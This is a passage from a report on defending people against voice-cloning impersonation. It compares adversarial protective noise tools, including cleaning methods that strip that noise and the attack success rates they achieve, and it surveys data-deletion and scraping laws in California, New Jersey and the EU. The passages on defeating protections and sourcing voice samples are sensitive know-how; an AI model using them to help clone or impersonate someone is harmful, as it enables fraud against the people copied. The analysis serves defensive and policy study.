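Researchers tested the protection on 600 convincing clones from five cloning systems, all of which had passed speaker verification. When they repeated the cloning from protected recordings, three verification programs rejected between 98.5% and 100% of the new clones. People who compared the new clones with the real speakers rated them 4.9 out of 5 for dissimilarity.

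Four of the five cloning systems in this test were openly available and used networks that AntiFake also used, so only the fifth, a commercial product, tested AntiFake against an unknown system. Noise designed for a single network protected at most 17% of recordings from that product, while noise designed for all four networks protected 97.7%. Designing for all four also lowered the sound quality score from about 3.8 to 3.4.

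That is still close to the 3.45 that Yu and colleagues measured for a standard collection of unaltered recordings. The 24 people who tried AntiFake rated its output 3.5 on average and transcribed every clip correctly. But in Xu's test against a product from the same commercial company, AntiFake's output scored only 2.3. Xu was comparing AntiFake with Xu's own new method and may have had less reason to find AntiFake's best settings, but the gap suggests that the noise can be quite obvious.

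Xu's method uses a model of hearing to estimate how much noise the louder sounds in a recording will hide from a listener, and keeps the added noise close to that limit. The altered recordings scored 3.4 in the same test, and verification software rejected 71.5% of the clones made from them, compared with 81.8% for AntiFake. When Xu designed the noise for a particular cloning system, the software rejected at least 94% of clones from two systems but only 43% to 68% from another.

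### Misleading a finished system or spoiling its training

AntiFake's noise is meant to thwart ready-made cloning systems, which need only a short sample. A fraudster with several minutes of someone's speech can also train a system further on that voice. Because the system then adjusts to the recordings, noise that only disguises the speaker in a single sample may not prevent cloning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, designed noise to spoil this extra training. Their software tests each change on a cloning model of its own and looks for the noise that achieves the following:

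minimise over *δ*: *A*(*δ*) + *β* × *B*(*δ*) + *α* × *P*(*δ*), with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

*A* is the difference between the model's output and the protected recording, *B* is the difference between the output and random noise, and *P* measures how much the change harms the recording for listeners. *α* and *β* set the weight of each part, and *ε* is again the largest change allowed.

A model learns by correcting its errors. Making *A* small means the noise makes the recording easy to reproduce, so few errors remain and the model learns little about the voice. Making *B* small also pushes the model towards producing noise instead of speech.

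Zhang and colleagues trained five cloning systems on recordings of one audiobook reader. The clones' similarity to the real voice was 0.47 to 0.67 when the recordings were unprotected, 0.31 to 0.49 when they had ordinary random noise added, and about 0.2 or less when they were altered with SafeSpeech. Speech-recognition software also got most of the words wrong in clones made from the SafeSpeech recordings.

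AntiFake did better in this test than its design suggests, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.25, so the two kinds of noise overlap in practice. SafeSpeech's clearest advantage was that it made the cloned speech harder to understand. It also worked against five ready-made systems, with a highest similarity of 0.30 after protection.

The protection worked less well on a second collection of recordings, from 18 speakers. Two of the five trained systems produced clones with an average similarity of about 0.27, above the 0.25 that Zhang and colleagues count as a successful copy. One of the two also produced clear speech, with only 17% of words wrong.

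In a survey of 80 people, speech from a system trained on recordings protected with SafeSpeech scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.7 when the recordings were unprotected. Nearly everyone thought the protected recordings still sounded like the original speaker, but the recordings scored only 3.2 for naturalness. The noise was about 18 decibels quieter than the speech, or roughly an eighth of its amplitude. Many listeners would hear that, especially in a quiet recording.

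### What happens when someone cleans the recording

All of these results depend on what the fraudster does to the recording before cloning the voice. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether cleaning a protected recording makes the voice copyable again. They used six cloning systems and three kinds of protective noise (AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard). They started with 739 clones of unprotected speech that had passed at least one of two verification programs, then repeated the cloning from protected and cleaned recordings.

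| Protection | Clones accepted without cleaning | After the best existing cleaning method | After the researchers' new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% to 16% | 40% to 45% | 66% to 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73% to 78% | 75% to 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66% to 71% | 72% to 83% |

The ranges show the results from the two verification programs. Twenty listeners also found that clones made from cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones.

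AntiFake resisted existing cleaning methods best, but lost most of its effect against the new one. When another team used the same cleaning method in *TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a speech model, AntiFake's protection rate fell from 97% to 41%.

Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio developed *VocalBridge*, a method for removing protective noise from recordings. Their tests extend the finding to more kinds of noise. Risky Bulletin's *Voice cloning defenses still weak, can be bypassed* lists five protections that *VocalBridge* was tested against, including AntiFake and SafeSpeech. The *VocalBridge* paper (2026) concludes that current protective noise is fragile.

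The noise could be designed to survive cleaning. Fan and colleagues tried this against one cloning system, giving the protection software full knowledge of their cleaning method, but a verification program still accepted more than 80% of the clones. In similar tests of VocalBridge, verification software accepted more than 75% of cleaned samples in some cases, according to Help Net Security's *Voice cloning defenses are easier to undo than expected*. A real speaker would be worse off, because she wouldn't know which cleaning method a fraudster would use.

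Protective noise still offers some protection after attempts to remove it. Ordinary noise-removal software, which isn't built to remove protective noise, often does little. *RVCBench* reports that such software only slightly improved clones made from recordings with SafeSpeech's noise, and most remained noticeably worse than clones of unprotected speech. Even the specialised method failed on roughly a quarter to a third of recordings protected with AntiFake. A fraudster in a hurry might give up and imitate somebody else.

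But this advantage may not last. A cleaning method is difficult to invent but much easier to reuse once someone has turned it into software. According to Help Net Security, VocalBridge users do not need to know anything about the speaker, so one program could clean recordings of thousands of people.

A more basic difficulty is that listeners must still be able to recognise the finance director, so the protected recording has to keep the features that identify her voice to them. The added noise works because cloning networks respond to sound differently from people. A future system that responded more as people do would probably not be affected by it.

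### Newer cloning systems and repeated attempts

Yu and colleagues warned in 2023 that future cloning systems might not use a separate description of the speaker. Microsoft's VALL-E already worked without one. Noise designed to target such descriptions might still disrupt systems that don't use them, but there is no guarantee that it will.

Fan and colleagues also tested two cloning systems that AntiFake's noise did not specifically target. Even when the recordings had not been cleaned, verification software accepted 33% to 46% of the clones these systems made. AntiFake's results against the commercial company's products also fell, from 97.7% in the 2023 test to 81.8% in Xu's. The two tests used different recordings and verification software, so the fall doesn't prove that the newer product was more resistant to AntiFake, but the 2023 figure is a poor guide to how well AntiFake protects recordings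 today.

*RVCBench* tested the noise that SafeSpeech adds to recordings against 18 cloning systems, several of them newer than SafeSpeech. The noise disrupted most of the 18, so it can work against some systems that were developed after it.

Fraudsters still have the advantage of time, because a recording published today has to resist every cloning system and cleaning method that appears while copies of it survive. The publisher can replace the version on its website with a better protected one, but can't change copies already downloaded.

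A fraudster can also try many clips. Suppose a protection method fails on 2.3% of clips, as AntiFake did against the commercial product in 2023, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one of 30 clips can be cloned is 1 − 0.977^30, or about 50%. At five seconds each, 30 clips add up to only two and a half minutes of speech. The fraudster could also tell which clone had worked, because he can still hear the real voice in the protected recording.

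Protection may not fail independently from clip to clip. Yu and colleagues argue that altering all of a person's clips towards the same false voice limits how much extra clips help a fraudster. Some speakers might then be well protected in every clip and others in almost none. Whether or not the failures are independent, a success rate for single clips overstates how well someone with an hour of speech online is protected.

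### Compression, re-recording and unprotected copies

Video platforms usually compress uploads, partly by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. This could also remove protective noise that is meant to go unnoticed. *SceneGuard* (2025) criticises faint protective noise for this reason and proposes adding audible background sound that suits the scene instead. Café noise might be acceptable behind an interview, but the pump company would probably not want it behind its results call.

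The available tests suggest that compression weakens some protection without removing it. MP3 compression raised the average similarity of clones from SafeSpeech recordings to the speaker's real voice from 0.20 to 0.26, just above the threshold for a successful copy, but speech-recognition software still got 94% of the clones' words wrong. Xu put protected recordings through four common kinds of audio processing, and verification software still rejected more than 91% of the clones. Those four did not include the specialised cleaning that defeated AntiFake.

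Designers can also put the noise where compression is less likely to remove it. *MUTE* (2026), a method for protecting voices from use in fake talking-head videos, confines its changes to the main frequencies of speech. People hear those frequencies well, so they are more likely to notice the noise. A platform could add the noise after compressing a video, so that its own compression would not remove it, but it could not control what happened when somebody edited the video and uploaded it elsewhere.

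Someone could also play a protected recording through a loudspeaker and re-record it. The room and microphone would change the noise but also make the voice less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeSpeech still worked in physical tests, including continuous protection on site. However, a fraudster who can use cleaning software has little need to re-record the voice.

Unaltered recordings are the more serious problem. If the trade association adds noise to its official video of the finance director, an audience member's phone still captures her natural voice. Years of her old results calls are also online, and about thirty seconds of unaltered speech is enough for a good likeness. Protecting new recordings would do almost nothing for her unless the company also replaced the old ones and no copies remained.

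Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice* says that anyone who sends even occasional voice messages has already given the world enough material to clone their voice. The messages do contain enough speech, but most are private, and a fraudster would have to get them from a recipient or a stolen account.

### Who could use it

Protective noise would help most when someone is about to appear in public for the first time. If the pump company's controller has no recordings online and agrees to speak at a conference, protecting the video of that talk could keep an impersonator from getting an easy sample. This would work only if the organiser cooperates and nobody else films the talk.

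**Conference organisers** are well placed to add the noise because they hold the original file and can process it before anyone downloads it. The earlier AntiFake tool needed about 197 seconds for a short clip on a consumer graphics card, so an hour of speech in five-second clips would take about 39 hours. At Xu's average of about two seconds per clip, it would take 26 minutes, though on a much more powerful processor. Organisers would also have to accept worse sound for every viewer to protect people who may never become targets.

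**Broadcasters** have the same difficulty with quality, and their viewers probably expect better sound. Their archives also contain recordings of thousands of speakers, many of whom appear in other broadcasters' archives, where their voices would remain unprotected.

Platforms could protect far more people, including those who have never heard of the technique. However, they would give anyone developing a way to remove the noise a single, widely used kind to study. An opt-in setting for speakers would avoid altering music and old recordings, but few people would probably use it.

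Individuals can add noise to recordings they post themselves, but not to a colleague's video or an employer's podcast. In 2023, WashU, where Yu and colleagues developed AntiFake, described the software as suitable for short clips, which would make it better suited to voice notes and brief social media videos than to lectures. Keeping the unaltered originals is useful because a person who later loses the ability to speak may want a good clone of their own voice.

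None of these users can easily check that the protection works. A recording that defeats one cloning program may fail against another, so Fan and colleagues warn that protective noise could create a false sense of security. A speaker who believes she is safe may publish more than she otherwise would. Adding the noise is a reasonable extra precaution for a recording that will be published anyway, but it is not a good reason to publish one.

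### Watermarks do a different job

A watermark is also a faint pattern in a recording, so it is easy to confuse with protective noise. It is meant to let software identify the recording, or speech made from it, afterwards, and it does not make the voice harder to clone.

A cloning company can watermark all the speech its product generates, so that anyone with the right detector can tell it is synthetic. This could help a bank examine a suspicious voice message, but the Fideuram chairman had no such detector on his phone. A fraudster who runs openly available cloning software on his own computer can also leave the watermark out.

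A publisher can instead put a watermark in a genuine recording. Xu notes that some watermarks tend to survive cloning, which would let someone trace a fake voice to its source recording. Investigators seldom establish where fraudsters obtained a voice, and a watermark in the lawyer's public talks might have shown this in the Fideuram case. It would have worked only if the fraudsters had used one of those talks, the watermark had survived the telephone line, and somebody had recorded the call.

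## Laws on deleting and collecting personal data

Some laws let people have information about themselves deleted, and others restrict who may collect it. The American deletion laws mainly affect the contact details and profiles that data brokers sell, and do almost nothing about recordings. They could still make impersonation harder, because the people who impersonated officials probably found private phone numbers harder to get than recordings of the officials' voices.

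### One request to every registered broker

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to register with the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, and to delete people's data on request. Californians previously had to ask each broker separately, and some brokers made that difficult. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) mentions 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept the pages out of Google's search results.

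Since 1 January 2026, Californians have been able to send one request to all registered brokers through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains how the matching works. A person enters details such as their name, date of birth, postcode and email address. The platform hashes each entry, turning it into a string of characters that is always the same for the same entry but hard to reverse. Brokers download the hashed lists, put their own records into the same format, hash them and look for identical strings.

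A broker that finds a match must delete all the information it holds about that person, including details the person never entered, unless the information is exempt. But even a small difference in an entry produces an unrelated string, so it won't match. If a broker has only an old email address for someone, it will find no match unless that person enters the old address too.

Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026. They must download the lists at least every 45 days and delete any data they later collect about the same person. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a new law that shortens the 45-day cycle to 30 days.

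If an entry matches several people, the broker may keep the data but can't sell or share it. In *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*, the law firm Kelley Drye expects many brokers to find no match because they identify people only by their own advertising codes. Those brokers are probably also the least useful to an impersonator, who wants a named person's phone number.

### Requests, brokers and fines

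More than 300,000 people had signed up for California's DROP platform by June 2026, when the state had 581 registered data brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). By late November the platform had more than 600,000 users, according to Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026). That is less than 2% of Californians who use the internet, based on a CalPrivacy board member's figure of roughly 35 million in PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*.

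CalPrivacy says that each user has had more than 200 deletions on average. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that this figure depends on brokers' own reports. A broker can accurately report a record as deleted whether it held one field or a full profile, and it may have kept exempt data and backup copies. Tobin writes for a company that offers a privacy app, but quotes the regulations to support these points. Independent audits of brokers will not begin until 2028.

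The penalty for failing to delete is $200 per request per day, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. In theory, a broker that wrongly ignored requests from all 600,000 users could owe $120 million a day.

The fines reported so far are much smaller and are for failing to register on time, which costs companies $200 a day. One company paid more than $40,000 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a later fine of $36,400, equivalent to 182 days' delay. Brokers have asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during the first year of deletions, so it is too early to tell how strictly the agency will punish a broker that registers but does not delete people's data.

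### What brokers may keep

The Delete Act exemption that matters most for impersonation covers publicly available information. California's definition of personal information excludes lawfully available government records, such as property records. It also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has made public, or that comes from widely distributed media.

Suppose the pump company's finance director lives in California. A registered broker that sells her private mobile number would normally have to delete it. If the broker copied her job title from her public professional profile, it could argue that the title is exempt. The professional network can keep her profile, because she gave it the information directly.

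The exemption for public information is less clear when companies aggregate it. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that a company's inferences about a person can be personal information even if the company drew them from public sources. A data broker might therefore be able to keep a person's public posts but have to delete its own estimate of that person's wealth or travel habits.

California's legal definition of personal information includes audio, so it covers voice recordings. A broker that held a recording of the director's private phone call under her name would normally have to delete it. Her conference talk would probably be exempt as public material. The trade association that posted the talk would not usually be a data broker, because it does not sell data about strangers.

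DROP also can't search for a voice, because the details people enter are text, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and vehicle identification numbers. A broker with an unlabelled recording of the director would have no text to match against her request.

### New Jersey's Daniel's Law

Daniel's Law protects far fewer people. It covers current and former judges, prosecutors and police officers, among others, and their immediate families. New Jersey passed it in 2020 after a lawyer found a federal judge's home address, went to the house, killed her son and wounded her husband.

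A covered person can tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished home phone number. The company has ten business days to comply. If it doesn't, it owes at least $1,000 for each violation, and the person can sue or assign the claim to someone else.

Mass lawsuits became possible because people could assign their legal claims to someone else. The company Atlas Data Privacy sends the notices for its subscribers, who pay a fee and assign it their claims. If it wins, it shares the damages with them, according to a court document published by New Jersey Courts. About 19,000 people have subscribed. Mondaq's *Daniel's Law Update* reports more than 150 lawsuits in January and February 2024.

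One violation for each of 19,000 subscribers would cost a company at least $19 million. A police officer would seldom find it worthwhile to sue alone over $1,000, so pooling the claims makes the law a much greater threat to brokers. It also gives Atlas a financial interest in finding companies that miss the deadline. JD Supra's *NJ Privacy Law Litigation Continues in the Midst of Uncertainty* describes proposed legislation intended partly to curb the lawsuits.

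The law can remove some of the contact details someone would need to impersonate a judge, but it does not apply to recordings of the judge's voice. It would protect the pump company's finance director only if she belonged to a covered person's immediate family, and then it would remove only her home address and unpublished home number. Her office number, professional profile and talks would remain.

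New Jersey has a separate data broker law that took effect in June 2026 and bans some sales of sensitive data. Regulators have postponed broker registration until spring 2027, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

### The free speech challenge

The companies that Atlas sued argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under a test called strict scrutiny, American courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content unless the government shows that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Protecting judges from murder is clearly a compelling interest, so much of the dispute is about whether Daniel's Law restricts too much speech.

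In a brief supporting the law, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), an American advocacy group, argues that courts should apply at most a less demanding test than strict scrutiny when a law regulates the commercial disclosure of personal information. On this view, selling a home address is more like an ordinary business practice than like publishing an opinion.

In 2024, a federal district court refused to dismiss the lawsuits. It upheld the law by interpreting it to make companies liable only if they were negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care. The companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, which asked New Jersey's highest court whether that interpretation was correct.

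In August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) that a company that misses the deadline is liable even if it was not careless. The law requires "willful or reckless disregard of the law" for punitive damages but sets no such condition for actual damages, and legislators removed wording about a "reasonable person" in 2022. The court concluded that both choices were deliberate.

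The district court had given the example of a company that missed the deadline because of a natural disaster. If it had 19,000 notices to process, it could owe $19 million. Free speech lawyers worry that companies facing that risk would remove lawful information to be safe. In Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, First Amendment experts say the ruling has probably doomed the law.

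The companies gained further support in October, when another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. However, that law let officials sue a company without notifying it first, as Smalley (2026) explains in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, so a broker could have owed damages to a police officer who had never contacted it. New Jersey's law gives a company ten business days to act on a notice before it can be sued. The West Virginia decision is therefore only moderate evidence of how the Third Circuit will rule.

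The Third Circuit heard arguments in July 2025 but had not ruled by late October 2026. Daniel's Law remains in force in the meantime. In September, the court refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

In an earlier case, a newspaper editor found that the police director of New Brunswick, New Jersey, lived in Cape May, about two hours' drive away, and wanted to publish the director's street address. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the law could prevent this, but that the editor could still report the town. The town was enough to show readers that the director lived far from the city he served. A journalist investigating whether an official owns undeclared property would have more trouble reporting the story without the address.

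### The withdrawn federal broker rule

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, proposed a change that would have required many data brokers selling income data or credit histories to follow the same rules as credit bureaus. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows credit bureaus to provide reports on people only for certain purposes, such as deciding whether to lend to them.

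The proposal would also have made it much harder to sell "credit header" data to anyone willing to pay. This data consists of the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details that credit reporting companies collect to prepare their reports. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying it was no longer necessary or appropriate.

The rule would have protected even people who had never heard of it, whereas Californians have to find DROP and sign up. It could have kept some of the finance director's contact details from buyers with no permitted purpose, but it would not have affected her talks, her professional profile or contact details from other sources.

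Companies that check identities objected that they use the same data to detect fraud. A bank might, for example, compare a new customer's address and phone number with header data to see whether the applicant is an impostor. This objection has some force, but the permitted purposes could have been written to allow such checks without allowing sales to the general public.

### Public data in Europe

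The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no general exemption for public information. It defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, whether in a private file or on a website. A company that copies a finance director's professional profile is processing personal data and needs a legal basis to do so.

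Companies that collect public pages often rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, they must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the person's rights do not outweigh it. They usually have to inform the person within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort. Journalists and researchers have exemptions, and the regulation does not apply to purely personal activities, such as keeping a friend's photographs.

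People can ask a company to delete their data, but the company can sometimes refuse. If the finance director lived in the Netherlands, she would have a good chance of getting a broker that sold her private number to delete it. The trade association might refuse to delete the video of her talk, arguing that its members have a legitimate interest in watching it. She would have a stronger case if the association had relied on her consent to post the video, because she could withdraw that consent.

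Since the EU's highest court ruled against Google in 2014, people have been able to ask search engines to remove certain links from the results for their name, even when the page stays online lawfully. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, which is greater for someone with a prominent role. An executive could probably get a link to an old family blog removed more easily than a link to her earnings call.

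A voice recording is personal data if someone can identify the speaker. The regulation gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify a person uniquely, such as the data a bank uses to recognise customers by voice. Cloning software can reduce a voice to a similar list of numbers, but the extra protection may not apply because the software's purpose is to imitate the speaker, not identify them. The ordinary rules still apply, and a fraudster has no legitimate interest in copying a voice to steal money.

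Chen and colleagues criticise European and Californian law for relying on explicit identifiers such as names. This seems too harsh, since the European definition of personal data covers information about people who can be identified indirectly, and California's includes inferences. But their profiling system shows that although people can ask a website to delete a page, they can't easily object to a conclusion that software will draw only when a stranger asks about them. Chen and colleagues also describe cases where AI search tools kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

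In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined an American facial recognition company €20 million for building a database from public photographs on the web, and the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. This makes the fines difficult to collect, and a fraudster who hides his identity would be even harder to punish.

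### The EU AI Act covers faces but not voices

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by scraping images of faces from the internet or security camera footage without targeting particular people. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Such a database lets a stranger use a photograph of someone to find their name and other pictures of them, whereas an impersonator usually starts with the name. The ban could make it harder to identify the finance director's colleagues in a photograph, but it would not stop anyone from collecting pictures of her to make a fake video, because that is not untargeted scraping and does not create a facial recognition database.

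The European Commission confirmed in guidelines on the Act that the ban on scraping faces does not cover voice samples, although the GDPR still applies. A company could therefore break the ban by collecting faces from conference videos, but not by collecting speech from them.

### Scraping public pages in the United States

Casoria and Romano list two American cases as the main law on scraping LinkedIn and Facebook. Both cases were disputes between companies, and neither decided the rights of the people whose information is on those sites.

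The first was *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave, then sold the predictions to employers. LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop and argued that further copying would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the copying probably would not violate the Act, because the Act prohibits access "without authorization" and anyone could view the profiles without logging in.

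hiQ eventually lost, though people often cite this ruling as proof that scraping public pages is legal. Later that year a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. The companies then settled, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled in *Meta v. Bright Data* that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Meta dropped its remaining claim the following month. A website with differently worded terms might win a similar case.

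The two cases suggest that those courts are unlikely to treat copying pages anyone can see as hacking, but that copying pages behind a login can break a contract. The same reasoning would apply to a public video of a talk, although neither case was about voice recordings. The cases did not settle whether scraping violates copyright or privacy law.

Making scraping illegal would do little to stop a fraudster from downloading one video, because he already plans to break more serious laws. It could do more to restrict companies that collect and sell millions of profiles, some of which may reach fraudsters. But it would also affect search engines, journalists and academic researchers. For example, researchers had to collect public pages to measure how much companies expose about their staff.

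### One executive under each law

The table assumes that the finance director lives in the place where each law applies and makes every request available to her.

| Law | Broker listings | Professional profile | Conference videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Delete Act | Registered brokers that match her must delete non-exempt details | Stays online | Stay online |
| Daniel's Law | No change unless she is covered through a relative | Stays online | Stay online |
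| Withdrawn federal rule | Brokers could have sold some details only for permitted purposes | Would have stayed online | Would have stayed online |
| GDPR | She has a good chance of having private details deleted | She can delete it, and companies that copy it need a legal basis | She can object, but the organiser may have good reasons to refuse |
| EU AI Act | No change | Stays online, but companies can't scrape her photograph for an untargeted facial recognition database | Stay online, with the same limit on scraping her face but none on her voice |
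| US scraping cases | No change | Copying the public version is probably not hacking | Not decided |

Only the GDPR gives her a realistic chance of removing the videos, and even a successful request would leave any copies that other people had downloaded. The laws are much more useful for removing her private phone number. An impersonator would need that number to deceive her, but probably not to phone the controller while posing as her.

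### How well removal works

In a study published in 2024, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, signed up 28 volunteers with seven commercial services that ask brokers to remove people's details. It checked 13 websites that sell information about named people and found 332 listings at the start. After four months, the services had removed 117 of them, or 35%.

Results varied widely between services, and the best removed about two-thirds of the listings. The researchers also submitted requests by hand for four other volunteers and removed about 70%. Four people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that paying for a service is no more effective than a few hours of careful work. The study was done before DROP, and these services usually had no legal power to make a broker comply.

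CalPrivacy's average of more than 200 deletions per user is encouraging, but it counts deletions that brokers report, whereas Consumer Reports checked whether listings had disappeared. CalPrivacy plans to review brokers' activity and results from the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Searching for a sample of users before and after their requests would be a better test.

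A phone number can remain easy to buy even when most deletion requests succeed. Suppose 20 brokers sell the finance director's private number and each has a 95% chance of deleting it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 delete it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At the 35% success rate in the Consumer Reports study, about 13 brokers would still have it.

A fraudster targeting her specifically needs only one of those listings. Partial removal probably gives more protection against gangs that contact thousands of people, because they may check a single source and move on. Neither the Consumer Reports study nor the agency's figures show whether people who remove their details receive fewer fraudulent calls.

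Deletion also reduces the amount of data that thieves can steal. IAPP's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* reports that Tom Kemp, CalPrivacy's director, said even well-meaning brokers can suffer data breaches. A broker can't leak a person's data after deleting it, but deletion doesn't remove copies that were already stolen.

Brokers reply that deletion can help criminals by removing data that banks use to recognise them. California lets brokers keep information they need for security, which should protect the most important uses. Broker data is a weak way to check who is calling, because impostors may be able to buy it too.

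## Publishing less, or trusting voices and faces less

Companies can take down their own pages without anyone invoking a deletion law. In December 2024 several American health insurers did this within days because they feared for their executives' lives. Although they weren't trying to prevent impersonation, what happened to the information afterwards is relevant to whether publishing less would prevent it.

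### The insurers' leadership pages

UnitedHealthcare's chief executive was walking to an investor meeting on 4 December 2024 when a gunman killed him outside a Manhattan hotel. By the next day, the insurer's leadership page, which had shown his portrait and biography, redirected to the homepage. *UnitedHealthcare and other major insurance companies pull company and board leadership bios* (Confino, 2024) reports similar changes at Elevance Health and its subsidiary Anthem.

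Other companies varied in how much they removed. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, Centene and CVS deleted their executives' photographs but kept the biographies, while Cigna, Humana and Molina changed nothing that week. The Daily Beast's *Health insurance executives' names wiped from sites* reports that the insurers Medica and CareSource also removed pages. *UPMC, other health care and insurance giants scrub leadership from web* (Troy, 2024) reports that in Pennsylvania, the hospital and insurance group UPMC took down photographs and biographies, while its competitor Highmark kept them.

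At least one early report appears to confuse two organisations. 404 Media's *Major Health Insurance Companies Take Down Leadership Pages* attributes a page listing 25 executives to Anthem, but the chief executive it names runs the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. Anthem seems to have removed a page too, so the general picture is right.

At least some of the information came back, or never entirely left.

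| Organisation | Removed in December 2024 | Published on its own site later |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent | Leadership page | Directors' ages and careers, in an April 2025 filing |
| UPMC | Photographs and biographies | Chief executive's biography, with a 2026 copyright line |
| CareSource | Biographies | Executives' biographies, undated |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Link to biographies | Six leaders' names and titles, undated |
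| CVS | Photographs | Leaders' names and titles, undated |

Some of these are not the pages that disappeared. UPMC's page *Leslie Davis* is in a section for journalists and may have been online throughout. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association gives names and titles without biographies, a compromise that could last. CareSource has a separate biography for each executive, so its withdrawal was probably temporary.

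A stored copy of UnitedHealthcare's *Our leadership* page still lists the murdered man as chief executive. This is evidence that a copy remained available after the page was taken down, not that the insurer restored the page.

### What the law required and what it did not

UnitedHealth Group's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders voting at the annual meeting, gives the age, career, committee posts and other board seats of ten directors. The company published it less than five months after the killing. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose the names, ages and recent careers of their directors and executive officers, and the pay of the most senior officers.

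Removing UnitedHealthcare's page made some people less visible. The page had described ten of the insurer's own executives, including its chief financial officer, and none of them is among the parent company's ten directors in the filing. A fraudster who wants a payment may find a subsidiary's finance chief more useful than a retired executive on the parent company's board.

The disclosure rules also do not require portraits or recorded speech. A listed company has to publish its results, but no US rule requires its executives to discuss them aloud. The pump company could therefore cancel its results calls and answer investors in writing. It would still have to name its finance director and disclose much of the other information an impersonator would use for a pretext, but it could withhold most of the material that shows its executives' faces or records their voices.

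Few companies use that freedom, because investors want to hear executives answer questions. UnitedHealth's executives spoke on a results call in January 2025, six weeks after the killing.

Some safety measures may have produced more recordings. Centene moved its investor day online after the shooting, and UnitedHealth held its 2025 annual meeting online, as it had before. An executive who speaks from a private office is safer from a gunman, but the webcast can give an impersonator clear recordings of the executive's voice and face.

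Companies must also disclose what they spend on their leaders' personal security, according to the ASIS International article *6 Months After Brian Thompson's Murder, What's Changed About Executive Protection?* Fortune (2024) reports that just over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies had disclosed such spending, with a median of about $98,000.

Companies publish other details by choice. UnitedHealth Group's *UHG announces executive leadership team changes* (2025) names executives who were moving to new posts and summarises their careers. Investors and customers have good reason to want this information, but a stranger can also learn from it which employees are about to get a boss whose voice they may not know.

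### The argument for publishing less

The argument that people and companies should publish less has three premises: impersonators use public material to copy people and choose targets, removing the material keeps it from them, and the drawbacks of removing it are acceptable.

Security consultants often argue for publishing less. In ITPro's *Deepfake business risks are growing*, Alexia Konstantinidi of the consultancy Kroll advises companies to find public recordings of likely targets and remove them where possible. Luke Cooper of the technology company SYTECH says every podcast appearance and conference recording provides material for cloning. On 3 December 2024, the FBI gave the general public similar advice, suggesting that people limit online images and recordings of themselves where possible and make their social media accounts private.

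### Do impersonators depend on public material?

Some impersonators have used public recordings. Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters who targeted Arup used YouTube footage, and Wiz's chief executive traced the clone of his voice to one of his speeches.

But the argument works only if impersonators would struggle without public material. Konstantinidi says that five minutes or less from a podcast, a video interview or a phone call can be enough for a very convincing clone, and publishing less does not stop someone from recording a phone call. Nobody has established where the voices came from in the Fideuram and Schwyz frauds, and the people who rang Clorox's help desk apparently did not need to copy a voice.

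Public material is still easier to collect than a private call, especially for a group that approaches thousands of companies. The case for publishing less is therefore stronger against large, careless campaigns than against a fraud aimed at one bank chairman.

### Does removal deny it to them?

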